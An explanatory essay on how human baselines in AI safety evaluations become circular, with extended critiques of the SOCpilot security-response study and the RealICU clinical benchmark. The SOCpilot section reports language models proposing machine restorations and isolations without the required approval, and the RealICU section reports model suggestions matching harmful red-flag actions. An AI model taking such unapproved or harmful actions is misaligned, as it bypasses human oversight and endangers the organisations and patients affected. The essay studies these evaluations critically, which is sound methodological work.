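# Circular human baselines in AI safety evaluations

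## How a human baseline can become circular

A safety evaluation of an AI system tests whether the system does, or could do, something harmful or forbidden. Ordinary benchmarks measure how well a system performs a task, so more capable models score higher. A more capable model does not necessarily score higher on safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which may rank below the far weaker GPT-2 on safety because it can produce weapon designs and GPT-2 cannot.

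A safety score is hard to interpret on its own. If a model breaks a company's approval rule in 10% of cases, that rate may be dangerously high, or it may be lower than the rate among the staff who do the job now. Evaluators therefore often compare the model's results with human results, which form the human arm of the comparison. Most papers call this the human baseline. A human arm is circular when the way evaluators built it wholly or partly determines the result they get from it.

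### What people use a human arm for

If an evaluation finds that a model breaks a rule more often than staff do, a hospital may keep the model off its wards, or a bank may require a person to approve every action the model proposes. A finding that the model makes fewer errors than clinicians is an argument for deployment. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) count policymakers among the people who need human baselines to interpret evaluations, and their review of 115 such baselines found shortcomings in the methods.

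Some measures include the human baseline in the score. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a harmful capability uplift ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is how well people do at a harmful task with the AI system's help and H is how well they do alone. Any error in H therefore affects U. Measuring H at half its true value doubles U, and measuring it as zero leaves U undefined.

In a live human arm, evaluators recruit people to do the same task under the same rules as the AI system. In *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026), for instance, 176 people did tasks equivalent to those of the AI agents, and under neutral instructions they broke copyright restrictions about 36.3% of the time. In a reconstructed human arm, evaluators derive the human results from records of people's earlier work, such as hospital charts or closed security tickets.

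Records come from working professionals with something at stake, and they cost little. Evaluators also turn to them because software can go back over old cases in a way that people can't. An evaluator can give an AI system the file of a past loan application and note its decision, but nobody can rerun the loan officer on that application, as D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. Some of what influenced the officer at the time may never have entered the file. When the cases are old, the human side of the comparison is limited to what the records preserve.

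Reporting standards are mostly written for live arms. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on chemical and biological safety evaluations, developers should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the AI system's. Readers of a reconstructed arm also need to know which records existed, which were left out and why, and who scored the rest. Even the simpler facts often go unreported. An audit in *HumanVQA* (2026) of 101 benchmark reports for models that answer questions about images found that 49 gave a human baseline and only one stated a time limit for the participants.

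Reconstructing a human arm from records does not in itself make it circular. For example, a complete log of who opened which door, checked against a list of who had permission, would make a decent human arm for a rule about restricted rooms. The arm becomes circular when the records are less likely to show people breaking the rule than those people were to break it in life.

### Records kept or dropped by outcome

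A town might compare a self-driving car with its newly licensed drivers, using the driving-test score sheets of everyone who passed. Running a red light is an automatic fail, so none of those sheets shows one. If the car runs one red light in a hundred trips, it looks more dangerous than every new driver. This is outcome filtering, which means keeping or dropping records according to how each case ended.

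Most filters leak. Some violating cases survive in the archive, and Bayes' rule gives the rate at which they turn up there:

P(violation | kept) = P(kept | violation) × P(violation) / P(kept)

The left-hand side is the violation rate an evaluator sees among the kept records. The right-hand side is the true violation rate multiplied by the chance that a violating case is kept, divided by the share of all cases that are kept.

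Suppose staff broke a rule in 200 of 1,000 cases, and the archive holds 10% of the violating cases and 80% of the compliant ones. The archive then contains 20 violations and 640 compliant cases, so the staff's observed violation rate is about 3% instead of 20%. An AI system that breaks the same rule in 12% of cases would look four times as bad as the staff, although the staff broke it more often. Selecting cases by how the staff behaved lowers the staff's measured rate but not the system's, unless the surviving cases are also easier, in which case the system's rate falls somewhat too.

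The same relation is simpler in odds. Let s be the survival chance of a violating case divided by that of a compliant case, here 0.1/0.8, or one eighth. The odds of a violation in the archive equal the true odds times s. True odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 32. For a true violation rate of 20%, the archive would give these figures:

| Survival of violating cases relative to compliant ones (s) | Violation rate in the archive |
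|---|---|
| 1 (no filtering) | 20% |
| 1/2 | 11% |
| 1/8 | 3% |
| 1/100 | 0.25% |
| 0 | 0% |

An evaluator who knows s can correct for the filter by dividing the observed odds by s, as long as s is above zero. If s is zero, the archive contains no violations whether the staff broke the rule in 2% of cases or in 90%, so the evaluator cannot recover the true rate. A filter can also over-represent violations, as a collection of accident reports does with cases that went wrong. With s at 8, the same staff would appear to break the rule two times in three.

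The hard part is finding s, because the evidence for it lies in the cases that are gone. Machine learning researchers met a close relative of this difficulty under the name of selective labels. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, used the example of bail: a court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge released that defendant. D'Amour ran into it with small loans. Where an officer had approved a loan and the AI system would have refused it, repayment data showed who was right. Where the officer had refused and the system would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment to look at. An evaluator can then only bracket the answer, by supposing that all of those applicants would have defaulted and then that none would. (With selective labels the outcome never comes about, whereas outcome filtering discards a case whose outcome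 somebody knew. In both, what a person did decides what the evaluator gets to see.)

A hospital study shows how much this can hide. In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) studied 2,676 patients resuscitated after cardiac arrest. For 1,650 (61.7%), life support was withdrawn because recovery was judged unlikely, so nobody can know whether they would have recovered. The researchers tried ten ways of handling these unknown outcomes. The resulting models performed about equally well on patients with known outcomes, but for 19.6% of the test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one method predicted no chance of recovery while another put it above 10%.

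*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) connects selective labels with what medicine has long called verification bias, which Begg and Greenes analysed in 1983. A test's accuracy is measured wrongly if only some patients go on to get a definite diagnosis and their selection depends on the test. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013) give an extreme example in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*. In a study of 1,366 children who had all had appendectomies, 96% of those with appendicitis and 95% of those without it had pain in the lower right abdomen. This would make the classic symptom seem useless for diagnosis, but Kohn and colleagues observe that a child almost has to have that pain to get an appendectomy.

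### Correct answers taken from the rule or from the people

A teacher loses the answer key to an exam and makes a new one from the answers of the best pupil, Anna. Anna scores 100%. Everyone else loses a mark wherever their answer differs from Anna's, including on questions she got wrong.

The answer key is the reference standard, meaning whatever an evaluation treats as correct (many papers call it "ground truth"). When evaluators use a professional's recorded decision as the reference standard and also report the professional's score against it, the professional is in Anna's position. The AI system's score then measures agreement with that professional. That may be useful, but an AI system that caught the professional's mistake would lose a mark for it.

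Diagnostic researchers call this incorporation bias. The test under study forms part of the standard used to judge it, which inflates both its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it flags) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* gives the everyday example of a study of whether a hand X-ray can predict surgery on a broken finger. The surgeons look at the X-ray when they decide whether to operate, so it naturally predicts their decision. The same paper criticises three studies of police officers' drug evaluations in which one roadside sobriety test served both as the test and as the proof of impairment.

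A partial overlap can also make a baseline circular. Kohn and colleagues describe a study in which two cardiologists read patients' charts and decided who had acute heart failure. The cardiologists did not see the results of the blood test being studied, but they did see the chest X-rays. The study then reported that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. This finding shows only that the two cardiologists gave heart size a lot of weight in their decisions.

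QUADAS, a checklist for grading diagnostic studies, asked whether the reference standard was "independent of the index test" (the test under study), in the wording reproduced by *Quality assessment of diagnostic before-after studies*. An independent standard is not always available. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, discuss a study of scans for blocked brain shunts that used the neurosurgeons' decision to operate as its standard, although the surgeons had seen the scans. They accept the choice as reasonable for lack of an independent standard, but note that it may have overstated the scans' sensitivity. When a person can score the work afresh, blind re-judging can often avoid this problem by having new assessors score human and AI work without knowing which is which.

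Psychologists who validate hiring tests call this problem criterion contamination. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), from SIOP, the American professional society for workplace psychology, gives the example of a supervisor who rates an employee's decisions on the job after learning that the employee got a top score on a reasoning test. The rating is supposed to check the test, but it now partly reflects the test score. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) adds that contamination does most damage when the irrelevant influence is correlated with what is being tested. A standard copied from the human arm is close to the worst case, because the influence favours every human result and no AI result.

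Evaluators can also compute the correct answer from a written rule, policy or definition, which gives a rule-derived label. This seems the obvious choice for questions about compliance. For example, if a parking rule allows two hours, a car's entry and exit times settle whether it broke the rule. The label becomes circular when the answers compared with it also come from the rule. If the car park's software writes the attendants' reports from the same two times, the reports will always agree with the rule, even if the attendants patrol badly.

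Hagmann and Riezler (2021), in *False perfection in machine prediction*, found this circularity in machine-learning research on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A consensus definition scores six organ systems by thresholds on measurements such as bilirubin and urine output, and a rise of two points following an infection counts as sepsis. They cite an overview of 22 studies that tried to predict sepsis. All but one computed their labels from such a definition, and their datasets also contained the measurements it uses. A model given those measurements can reach near-perfect accuracy by rediscovering the formula, but it fails on patients for whom they are missing. A human baseline can have the same defect. Suppose a ward's software calculates the score and raises an alert, and the staff click to confirm it. Their recorded diagnoses and the study's labels then come from the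 same calculation, so the staff's accuracy is little evidence of their judgement.

### Records with no place for a violation

A warehouse requires a half-hour break in every shift, and its timesheet program enters the break automatically. An auditor who reviews a year of timesheets finds every break recorded, even for people who worked straight through, because the timesheet has no way to show a missed break. This happens even though the rule is a good standard and nobody has discarded any records.

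Records of human work can look complete even when they cannot show certain violations, so the problem is easy to overlook. A list of actions without times cannot show that someone did them in the wrong order. A form with a compulsory "approved by" field that fills itself in cannot show that someone acted without approval. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this last case. It rebuilt a human baseline from the recorded tasks of security analysts, but it had no logs of real approvals, so the approvals attached to those tasks come from the study's own mapping rules. An AI system's proposed actions, by contrast, are usually scored as the system wrote them, including any violations.

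An investigator who plants a known violation in a record to see whether the scoring catches it will quickly expose the defect. The investigator couldn't even run this test on the timesheets, because they have nowhere to put a violation.

### Zeros that the design fixes

The driving-test sheets and the timesheets both show zero violations. This is no evidence of good conduct, even though it looks like very strong evidence.

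Statisticians who work with counts draw a distinction that applies here, between structural zeros and sampling zeros. Feng (2021), in *A comparison of zero-inflated and hurdle models for modeling zero-inflated count data*, uses the example of a high-risk behaviour. Structural zeros come from people who are not at risk of the behaviour and so could only score zero. Sampling zeros come from people who were at risk but did not do it during the study. Ecologists use the same terms. In *Bayesian joint models with INLA exploring marine mobile predator–prey and competitor species*, a structural zero is a stretch of unsuitable habitat where the species is not present, whereas a sampling zero occurs by chance.

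A count of zero violations in a human arm is a structural zero if the design made violations impossible to commit or record, and a sampling zero if a violation could have happened and been recorded. The copyright study with 176 people found a sampling zero in two of its task families, where participants told to respect copyright had a violation rate of 0.0%. The same design had recorded many violations under neutral instructions, so this zero reflects how participants behaved.

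Both kinds look the same on the page, and statistical software will compute a confidence interval for either. Barbieri and colleagues report no violations by analysts in 200 closed incidents, with a 95% interval from 0 to 1.88%. The interval contains the true rates at which a count of zero would not be too surprising. If analysts broke the rules in 1.88% of incidents, about one in fifty samples of 200 would still contain no violations. If they broke them in 20% of incidents, the chance of finding no violations would be 0.8 to the power of 200, roughly 4 in 100 billion billion, so a count of zero would effectively rule out a rate of 20%.

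That reasoning assumes that each of the 200 cases could have shown a violation. If none could, the probability of finding zero violations is 1 whatever the true rate, and the only justified interval is 0 to 100%. Collecting 2,000 such records would make the result more misleading, because the reported interval would shrink to between 0 and 0.19% without any new information about the staff.

Mixed cases are probably more common than pure ones. Feng writes the chance of a zero as π + (1 − π) × p(0), where π is the share of structural zeros and p(0) is the chance of a zero for everyone else. Structural zeros therefore multiply the average count by 1 − π. A true violation rate of 20% appears as 10% if half of an archive's records have no field for a violation, and as 5% if three quarters lack it. A borrowed answer key has a similar effect. If evaluators copied a random half of the answer key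 from the staff's own decisions, staff who err in 20% of cases will appear to err in 10%.

Circularity therefore comes in degrees, and a partly circular baseline can still be informative if we know which side it favours. Kohn and colleagues argue similarly that knowing the direction of a bias may permit useful inferences from a flawed diagnostic study. Suppose the archive omits some of the staff's violations, and the staff still break the rule more often than the AI system does on the same cases. Including the missing violations could only widen the gap, so the finding stands. With a structural zero, the staff could never appear worse than the AI system, however badly they behaved.

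## Security analysts with no violations in 200 incidents

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks and responds to them. When an alert is real, the team's analysts may save evidence, reset passwords or disconnect an infected machine from the network. Some of these steps need approval first, because disconnecting the wrong server can halt the business. Some centres now use language models to draft the response plan, which an analyst then reviews.

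In SOCpilot, Barbieri and colleagues tested whether such drafts follow a set of policy rules. Two models broke the rules in 36% to 87% of their plans, depending on the model and the prompt. The analysts who had handled the same 200 incidents broke none. The models' rates are informative, but the analysts' rate was certain to be zero before anyone counted violations, and readers can work out why from the paper's totals.

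### How SOCpilot scored plans and people

The 200 incidents are real cases from the operations centre of an anonymous financial organisation. The centre runs its cases on a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform, software that keeps a file and a task list for each incident. For every incident, the researchers prepared a package with the basic facts and a sample of the telemetry, the activity data from the organisation's machines.

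The study describes every response, human or AI, with a catalogue of five actions: collecting forensic evidence, isolating a machine from the network, resetting administrators' passwords, blocking outgoing traffic to an address, and restoring a machine to service. Four rules govern these actions:

- R1 makes a step mandatory when the telemetry contains a strong sign of a reverse shell, a connection through which an infected machine takes commands from an attacker.
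- R2 forbids restoring a machine before collecting forensic evidence.
- R3 requires approval for restoring a machine.
- R4 requires approval for isolating a machine.

A program called the verifier checks each plan against the rules. It contains no AI and always gives the same plan the same verdict, so its verdicts are rule-derived labels. When a plan includes a restoration or isolation without approval, the verifier counts a violation and deletes that action from the plan.

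The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each wrote two plans per incident, one for each prompt, for 800 plans in all. Both prompts included the catalogue, with a note of which actions need approval. One also included the policy text, which listed each active rule on its own line, with its prerequisite and a short reason.

Barbieri and colleagues reconstructed the human arm from 1,147 tasks in the old case files; the analysts wrote no plans for the study. The researchers converted each task into a catalogue action by matching keywords under fixed rules they call the mapping contract. Of these tasks, 765 became forensic collection, spread over all 200 incidents. Another 191 became isolation and 191 became password resets, each in 191 incidents. No task became a restoration or a traffic block.

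The conversion is fairly crude. About half of the matches (579) rest on a single keyword, and nearly all of those are for forensic collection. The isolation matches are better supported, since each rests on several keywords. This matters because isolation is the only action in the human arm that needs approval.

### The violation rates

| Source of the 200 plans | Plans with a violation | Restorations without approval (R3) | Isolations without approval (R4) |
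|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no policy text | 36% | 65 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, policy text | 87% | 173 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2, no policy text | 54% | 104 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2, policy text | 47% | 89 | 9 |
| Analysts' records | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Of the models' 466 violations, 431 were restorations. Every restoration a model proposed counted as a violation, so a model's violation rate is close to the share of incidents in which it proposed restoring a machine.

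The analysts' interval of 0 to 1.88% would be right if each of the 200 records could have contained a violation.

### Four rules the analysts could not break

R1 applies only when the telemetry shows the reverse-shell signature, and none of the 200 incidents has it. An analyst or a model could therefore have skipped the mandatory step in every incident without violating R1.

Restoring a machine before the forensic work violates R2. The analysts' records contain no restorations, so they cannot show a violation of this rule. The models also have no R2 violations, but they proposed 431 restorations and could have put any of them before the forensic work, so their result is some evidence of how they order a plan.

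R3 has the same gap on the human side. The files contain no restoration tasks, so the analysts' violation rate for restorations is zero out of zero. If there had been a restoration task, the verifier might well have flagged it, because the mapping contract supplies approvals only for isolation. The centre's analysts may not have restored machines in these cases, another department may have done it, or the task may have been on a list that the researchers did not have.

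R4 was the only rule that the analysts had a real opportunity to break. It required approval to isolate a machine, which they did in 191 of the 200 incidents. The case files could not show whether they had approval, and the study had no approval logs. When the software recognised a task as an isolation, the mapping contract also supplied the approval. An analyst who isolated a server without asking anyone would therefore have left the same record as one who waited for approval.

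So all four zeros were fixed in advance, for different reasons.

### What counted as a violation by a model

The models had no approval logs either, yet the verifier passed most of their isolations and rejected 35. The following is a possible explanation, inferred from the published totals.

Barbieri and colleagues counted the actions that a model proposed but that were missing from the analysts' record for the same incident. These included 431 restorations and 35 isolations, which exactly match the numbers of R3 and R4 violations. The match was inevitable for restorations, because the analysts' records contain none, but not for isolations.

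The analysts' records contain an isolation in all but nine of the 200 incidents. The four combinations of model and prompt produced 8, 9, 9 and 9 isolation violations. It looks as though the models proposed isolation in almost all of those nine incidents and the verifier rejected it each time.

In the other 191 incidents, the models wrote 764 plans. The paper reports 43 instances in which the analysts isolated a machine and the model did not, so the models must have proposed isolation in the remaining 721. The models had no more permission for these than for the 35 that failed, yet none of the 721 seems to have counted as a violation.

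Another published result supports this reading. The verifier deletes every action it counts as a violation, and the study measures "task coverage", the share of the analysts' recorded actions that a plan includes. Deleting an isolation that the analysts also recorded would have lowered a plan's coverage, but Barbieri and colleagues report that no plan lost any coverage. The 35 deleted isolations must therefore all have come from incidents where the analysts recorded no isolation.

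The coverage figures also make it possible to check the counts. Suppose the analysts' records for the 191 incidents all consist of the same three actions (forensics, isolation and a password reset), and the other nine consist of forensics alone. The models left out 43 isolations and 515 password resets, 558 actions in all, and each omission costs a plan a third of its coverage. Average coverage over the 800 plans should then be

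1 − 558 / (3 × 800) = 76.75%

The average of the four published coverage figures is also 76.75%.

The most likely explanation is that the mapping contract attaches an approval to every incident in which the analysts isolated a machine, and that this approval also covers a model's isolation in the same incident. The released code and incident files could confirm or refute this by showing whether isolation is approved in exactly those 191 cases.

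If the explanation is right, a "violation" in SOCpilot means a restricted action that is missing from the analysts' record. The analysts are then scored partly against their own record, and they cannot have a violation because none of their actions can be missing from it.

It helps to see what happens to R4 under other assumptions about approval. The figures for the models combine all 800 plans.

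| Treatment of an isolation with no approval log | Analysts in violation of R4 | Models in violation of R4 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved wherever the analysts isolated (apparently the study's treatment) | 0% | 4.4% |
| Approved for everyone | 0% | 0% |
| Approved for no one | 95.5% | 94.5% |

The last row includes 191 of 200 human records and 756 of 800 model plans. People and models differ little or not at all when they are treated alike, whether leniently or strictly. The difference on R4 appears only when approval is based on what the analysts did.

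The table also gives a more realistic range for the analysts than the published interval, which has an upper limit of 1.88%. Their records are consistent with isolating machines without approval in anywhere from 0% to 95.5% of incidents. The true figure could be even higher if they carried out some isolations without entering a task.

The same circularity affects one of the study's main claims for the verifier, that it removed 466 forbidden actions without reducing coverage. If the verifier deletes only actions missing from the analysts' record, coverage cannot fall, and precision, the share of a plan's actions that the analysts also recorded, must rise with every deletion. Barbieri and colleagues found that precision rose for both models under both prompts. This finding describes the plans correctly, but it is not independent evidence that the verifier keeps useful steps.

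### How the cases and the rules entered the study

Barbieri and colleagues used only cases marked "Complete". This may be harmless, since a centre eventually completes most of its cases. But it could also have excluded violations, because a case in which someone skipped an approval might stay open during a dispute or move to a restricted file. Judging the effect requires knowing how many cases the filter removed and why they were incomplete.

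The published violation count would have been zero with or without the filter. The filter would matter if someone repaired the human arm by adding real approval logs. The analysts could then fail, but the sample might be less likely to include the cases where they did.

The researchers added R4 after an audit of the same corpus. An audit is a sensible way to find gaps in a policy, but the incidents that shaped a rule are a poor test of who follows it. Isolation occurs in 191 of the 200 human records, so a rule against unapproved isolation would have put nearly all of them in violation if the mapping contract had not supplied approvals. Testing the rule on new incidents, with approvals taken from a log, would have kept the choice of rule separate from the result.

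### The authors' defence, and what survives

Barbieri and colleagues do not claim that the analysts' zero violations prove people are safer. They call the human baseline a "compliance anchor", not "an abstract provider-versus-human ranking", and describe it as a reference built from recorded workflow rather than a trace of what happened on the machines. They also state where the human approvals came from. All six of their significance tests compare one model or prompt with another, and none compares a model with the analysts.

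The paper includes the analysts because a study with only a verifier could show that the verifier corrected the plans, but not whether the corrected plans resemble what the centre does in practice. This is a fair point, and the human records do support some such comparisons. For example, the analysts reset administrators' passwords in 191 incidents, and the models left that step out of 515 of the 764 corresponding plans, about two thirds. This figure depends only on the keyword matching and involves no approval, and a centre considering either model would probably want to know it.

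The frequent restorations are informative in the same way. The models often chose to return a machine to service in cases where the analysts' task lists have no such step, which is a real disagreement about how to handle an incident. The paper's results table misleadingly presents this disagreement as a violation rate, above a row that gives humans a rate of 0 with a confidence interval. Someone who reads only the table will conclude that analysts almost never break approval rules. "Not measurable" would have been a better entry for the human row and would have matched the paper's own account of the baseline.

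The comparisons between prompts are much more reliable. Both prompts faced the same incidents and the same verifier, so whatever is odd about the definition of a violation applies equally to both. Claude's violation rate rose from 36% to 87% with the policy text, because it proposed 173 restorations instead of 65. GPT-5.2's rate fell slightly, from 54% to 47%. Barbieri and colleagues consider this drop borderline, although it passed their significance test. The change for Claude is far too large to be due to chance in which incidents they sampled.

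It is less clear that Claude's plans became more dangerous. The catalogue has no action for requesting approval, and an analyst reviews every plan before any action is taken, so a model that lists a restoration may be assuming that the reviewer will approve or refuse it. Reading a rule about restorations may have prompted Claude to include one, though the study was not designed to explain the effect. Barbieri and colleagues also ran an analysis in which the verifier passes the 466 actions to a human for approval instead of deleting them. Coverage stayed the same, but precision was lower, at 67% instead of 93% for Claude with the policy text. If these actions are treated as requests for approval, the policy text led Claude to make many extra suggestions for the analyst to check.

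The results were also stable. Three reruns of the whole corpus each produced between 422 and 435 R3 violations and exactly 35 R4 violations. If the inference above is right, the constant R4 count is weaker evidence of stability, because R4 violations could occur only in nine incidents with four plans each, for a maximum of 36.

The verifier works as described. It reaches the same verdict on the same plan and rules, regardless of which model wrote the plan or how the prompt was worded. A separate check with a larger set of 14 actions and 18 candidate rules triggered 17 of the rules, including ones that insert a missing step, so the software can handle more than approvals. A centre could reasonably use it to stop a model's unapproved actions from reaching an analyst's screen, and this use does not depend on how often analysts break the rules themselves.

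### What is known about analysts and their playbooks

Most of the relevant research concerns playbooks, the written procedures for handling a given kind of incident. Barbieri and colleagues cite Schlette, Empl and colleagues (2024), *Do You Play It by the Books?*, as a study that measured the gap between the steps in playbooks and the actions analysts choose. Such a measurement would be ideal to set beside the figure of zero violations. However, the version of the study submitted in April 2023, which is reprinted in Schlette's dissertation, *Collaborative Security with Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023), contains no such measurement.

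The manuscript does contain an analysis of 1,221 shared playbooks, a survey of 147 people and interviews with nine security professionals. It concludes that organisations do "play it by the books", but that each decides what its own books contain. In the survey, 40% of respondents said they used playbooks from outside their organisation, and all of those respondents had changed them to fit. Playbooks for a malware incident averaged about ten steps, with a standard deviation of nearly eight. Even a good measurement of how closely one centre follows its playbooks would therefore be hard to apply to another.

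The interviews come closer to R4. One participant said that the legal department approves playbooks and actions in advance. Another said that permissions matter, but added, "At times you have to act without [explicit] permission." Either situation could explain the isolations in SOCpilot, and the task list would look the same in both. The mapping contract was right to treat the 191 isolations as approved if the centre had a standing approval for isolating infected machines, but some of them were violations if the analysts sometimes acted before asking permission.

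Schlette also reports that some organisations take incidents involving business-critical systems "off-process", or restrict access to information about them. If the centre in SOCpilot does the same, the cases with the most pressure to skip an approval may be the least likely to appear in an ordinary archive. Another interviewee's team only advises on measures, because business units or outside companies run the infrastructure. Such an arrangement would explain why a centre's task lists contain no restorations. These remarks come from nine people, most of them at large companies headquartered in Germany, so they can't establish how common these practices are.

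*Toss If Perishable* (2026), a study of training for security analysts, reports that all analysts refer to playbooks, but senior analysts rely on them less often than beginners do. It describes analysts who cannot move beyond playbooks as likely to stagnate in their jobs. This is evidence that skilled people depart from written steps, but many of these departures are probably good judgement. For example, an analyst can skip an unhelpful diagnostic step and still wait for approval before isolating a server.

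*How Ready is Your Ready?* (Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, 2022) describes how people used playbooks in a working operations centre. Twelve employees of two organisations first wrote playbooks for two kinds of attack on user accounts, and outside experts judged about half of them too vague to use. One organisation then adopted the best ones. The researchers staged three unannounced exercises, involving five staff members in total. Experienced technicians used the playbooks successfully, while a novice struggled. After the team revised the playbooks and the arrangements around them, novices did better in the final exercise.

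Five people are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the exercises tested whether the playbooks were usable, not whether staff obtained approvals. Still, an observer could see participants fail, and one did have trouble. Stevens and colleagues also cite a survey in which 140 of 200 security staff reported using playbooks and 60 did not. Before the study, the two organisations had handled incidents ad hoc, so their staff had no plan to violate.

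Written procedures are also just one of many influences on an analyst under pressure. *SoK* (Biege, Brockhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 105 studies of incident response and sorted the factors that shape it. Procedures, playbooks and policies made up 16% of the organisational factors, the same share as tools and infrastructure and slightly less than management. These shares reflect what researchers chose to study, so they do not show how strongly each factor affects analysts.

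None of these findings measures how often analysts act without approval. But they make it doubtful that the rate is close to zero in every centre, and the interviewee who sometimes acts without permission is direct evidence that it happens. A centre that logs the time of each approval could find its own rate by counting the isolations carried out without prior approval.

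## Clinicians' recorded actions used as the correct answer

In SOCpilot, the analysts' own records apparently helped determine what counted as a violation. Many medical benchmarks go further and use clinicians' records as the whole answer key. The evaluator gives an AI model a patient's file up to a certain moment, asks what should happen next, and marks the answer correct if it matches what the hospital's staff did. *RealICU* (Shen, Shen et al., 2026) names three large databases of hospital records that benchmark builders use this way: MIMIC-IV, HiRID and eICU-CRD.

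Clinicians would score 100% against a key made from their own recorded actions, like Anna, the pupil whose exam answers became the answer key. Papers rarely need to state this figure, because readers assume it when they read a model's score of 80% as 20 points below a doctor's.

A little arithmetic shows how misleading this is. Suppose each decision has two options, the clinicians choose correctly 95% of the time, and so does the model, with unrelated mistakes. The two match when both are right or both are wrong:

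0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%

The model appears almost ten points worse than equally good clinicians. A model that was always right would score 95%, while one that copied everything the clinicians did, including their mistakes, would score 100%.

Agreement between a model and clinicians can't by itself show which is right. The position paper *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with clinicians and shows that the same answers fit opposite conclusions. The clinicians could be 87.6% accurate and the model 66.2%, or the model could be 100% accurate and the clinicians 78.5%. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) traces the problem to the goal of imitation, which ignores how much a treatment helps patients. If a medical community does not know how to treat a disease, perfectly imitating its decisions won't produce an effective treatment. The paper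 also acknowledges that some imitation is useful in medicine, because departing from standard practice can itself cause problems.

### Senior physicians review the record

Shen and colleagues built RealICU to test models without assuming that clinicians' recorded actions were correct. They took 94 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, each from a different patient, and balanced them by outcome. They divided the stays into 30-minute windows and sampled about ten per stay. Four fifths of the sampled windows came from busy periods, in which at least half of the recorded events were staff actions.

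At least two of five senior intensive-care physicians labelled each window independently. They could read the whole stay, including later events. They judged whether the patient was improving, stable or deteriorating, listed the acute problems, and named "red flags", meaning actions that could harm the patient at that point. They also rated the important actions that staff had taken, and could add ones that staff should have taken but didn't, which an answer key copied from the record could not include.

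Agreement between the physicians ranged from 0.826 for recommended actions to 0.985 for the patient's status, where 1 is complete agreement. Shen and colleagues dropped the windows on which the physicians disagreed, which left 930.

The physicians rated 2,196 recorded actions. They considered 72.45% best practice, 22.36% acceptable and 5.19% potentially harmful. About 114 actions were rated potentially harmful, and they occurred in 93 of the 930 windows.

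The record was at least acceptable about 95% of the time. That may be good enough for some purposes, but the record is a poor basis for a safety test, which is meant to catch the other 5% of cases. A model graded against the record would gain a mark for repeating any of the 114 harmful actions.

Many clinical decisions have several acceptable answers, but the record contains only the one that somebody chose. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), five experts rated every possible decision in a set of difficult sepsis cases before physicians saw them. Physicians without AI advice chose the best treatment in 106 of 225 decisions (47.1%), and their choices covered an average of 7.7 of the 14 to 16 options per case. If one physician's choice had been used as the correct answer, many of the others would have been marked wrong.

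### How the models scored

Shen and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-235B, each with four ways of handling the patient's history. The researchers gave the models only what was known at the time and removed the staff's actions in the current window. The models' five suggestions per window included between 15% and 53% of the recommended actions. The highest accuracy on patient status was 45.9%.

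The most alarming figure is that 47.3% of the suggestions from GPT-5.4, with a memory tool the researchers had designed, matched a red flag. This is not directly comparable with the clinicians' 5.19%, because reviewers rated the clinicians' actions one by one, whereas software compared the models' suggestions with a separate list of red flags. The clinicians also took only about 2.4 of the rated actions per window, while a model could offer five suggestions whether or not the patient needed anything.

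The 47.3% also conflicts with the paper's breakdown by disease. In the five largest disease groups, which cover 82% of the patients, the same system's rate ranges from 10.4% to 18.2%. Even if every suggestion for the other patients had matched a red flag, the average over all patients would be about 30%. On a larger set of 11,862 windows, labelled by Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of by physicians, the rate was 9%. The true rate of harmful suggestions may therefore be much lower than 47.3%.

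### Hindsight and disagreement

Knowing how a case ended helps a reviewer spot a treatment that did not work, but it can also make a sensible decision look like a mistake. For example, a doctor may give a blood thinner to a patient with every sign of a clot, and a reviewer who knows that the patient bled two hours later may call the treatment harmful. The figure of 5.19% probably includes some sensible decisions that turned out badly.

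Other features of the study could have raised or lowered the 5.19% figure. The reviewers knew that a colleague had taken each action, which may have made them lenient. Blind re-judging would remove that influence. The sample also favoured busy periods and had a fixed balance of outcomes, so the figure is not an estimate for intensive care in general.

Hindsight affects the models' scores too. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.987 on patient status when it could read the entire stay, but at most 0.365 when it saw only the past. These are F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false labels and have a maximum of 1. Shen and colleagues conclude that models have the medical knowledge but combine evidence poorly over time. They may be right, but part of the gap could arise because nobody could have known the answer yet. Having physicians label the windows without seeing what happened later would show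 how large that part is.

Dropping disputed cases makes the answer key more reliable, but it also makes the test less like intensive care, where doctors have to act in such cases too. Ten windows from each of 94 stays would make 940, so the researchers probably lost few whole windows. But they also removed individual labels on which the physicians disagreed: 1% of the labels for patient status, about 5% of those for acute problems, nearly 6% of those for recommended actions, and 13% of the red flags. A model will therefore avoid the penalty if it suggests an action that one senior physician considers dangerous and another does not.

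### Answers derived from guidelines

Evaluators can avoid relying on what clinicians did by taking the answers from medical guidelines. Xiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ObGynLongBench*, did this for pregnancy care, with the records of 976 patients at one hospital. They used language models for most of the work:

1. A model reads textbooks and guidelines and extracts rules of the form "if a patient has condition X, do Y within time T". It keeps numerical thresholds, such as a fasting glucose of 5.1 mmol/L.
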